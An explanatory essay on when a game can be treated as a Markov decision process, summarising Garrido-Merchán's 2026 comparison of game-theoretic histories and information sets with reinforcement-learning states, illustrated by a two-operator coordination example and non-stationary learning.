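Game theorists have long treated histories as basic. In a standard graduate textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, a game that unfolds over time is a set of histories, and a position in the game is the sequence of moves that led to it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares game theorists' models with those of reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán builds games from positions rather than histories, because this is closer to what a program stores, but calls the version with histories "the cleaner foundation".

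Game theory derives something like a state from what a player has seen, rather than assuming it in advance. In a card game, a player cannot see the opponent's hand, so many histories of the game look the same to that player. Game theorists call such a group of histories an information set. If the player never forgets anything, each information set corresponds to one history of the player's own actions and observations. Information sets do not show which of the player's histories could safely be merged, so game theory does not supply the compression either.

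For each correspondence, Garrido-Merchán asks whether the two models are the same thing under different names, whether a theorem converts one into the other without changing the solutions, or whether they only look alike. He also warns that a conversion may work for planning with a known model but be useless for learning from experience. The MDP over histories is an example.

An agent that treats other agents as part of its environment faces a problem that only looks like an MDP. Suppose two operators each go to machine A or machine B. The job needs both of them, so they earn 1 if they choose the same machine and 0 otherwise. For a manager who directs both, this is an MDP with one state and two optimal joint actions. If each operator works out an optimal plan alone, one may choose A and the other B, and they earn nothing.

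Learning separately does not restore the MDP. If the second operator goes to A 80% of the time, going to A is worth 0.8 to the first. If that falls to 30%, the same action is worth 0.3. As Garrido-Merchán explains, a single learner faces an MDP if the others keep their behaviour fixed, but not if they are also learning. The first operator could in principle predict the second's habits from the complete log of their shifts, but the log grows after every shift, and each operator's learning changes what the other has to learn.
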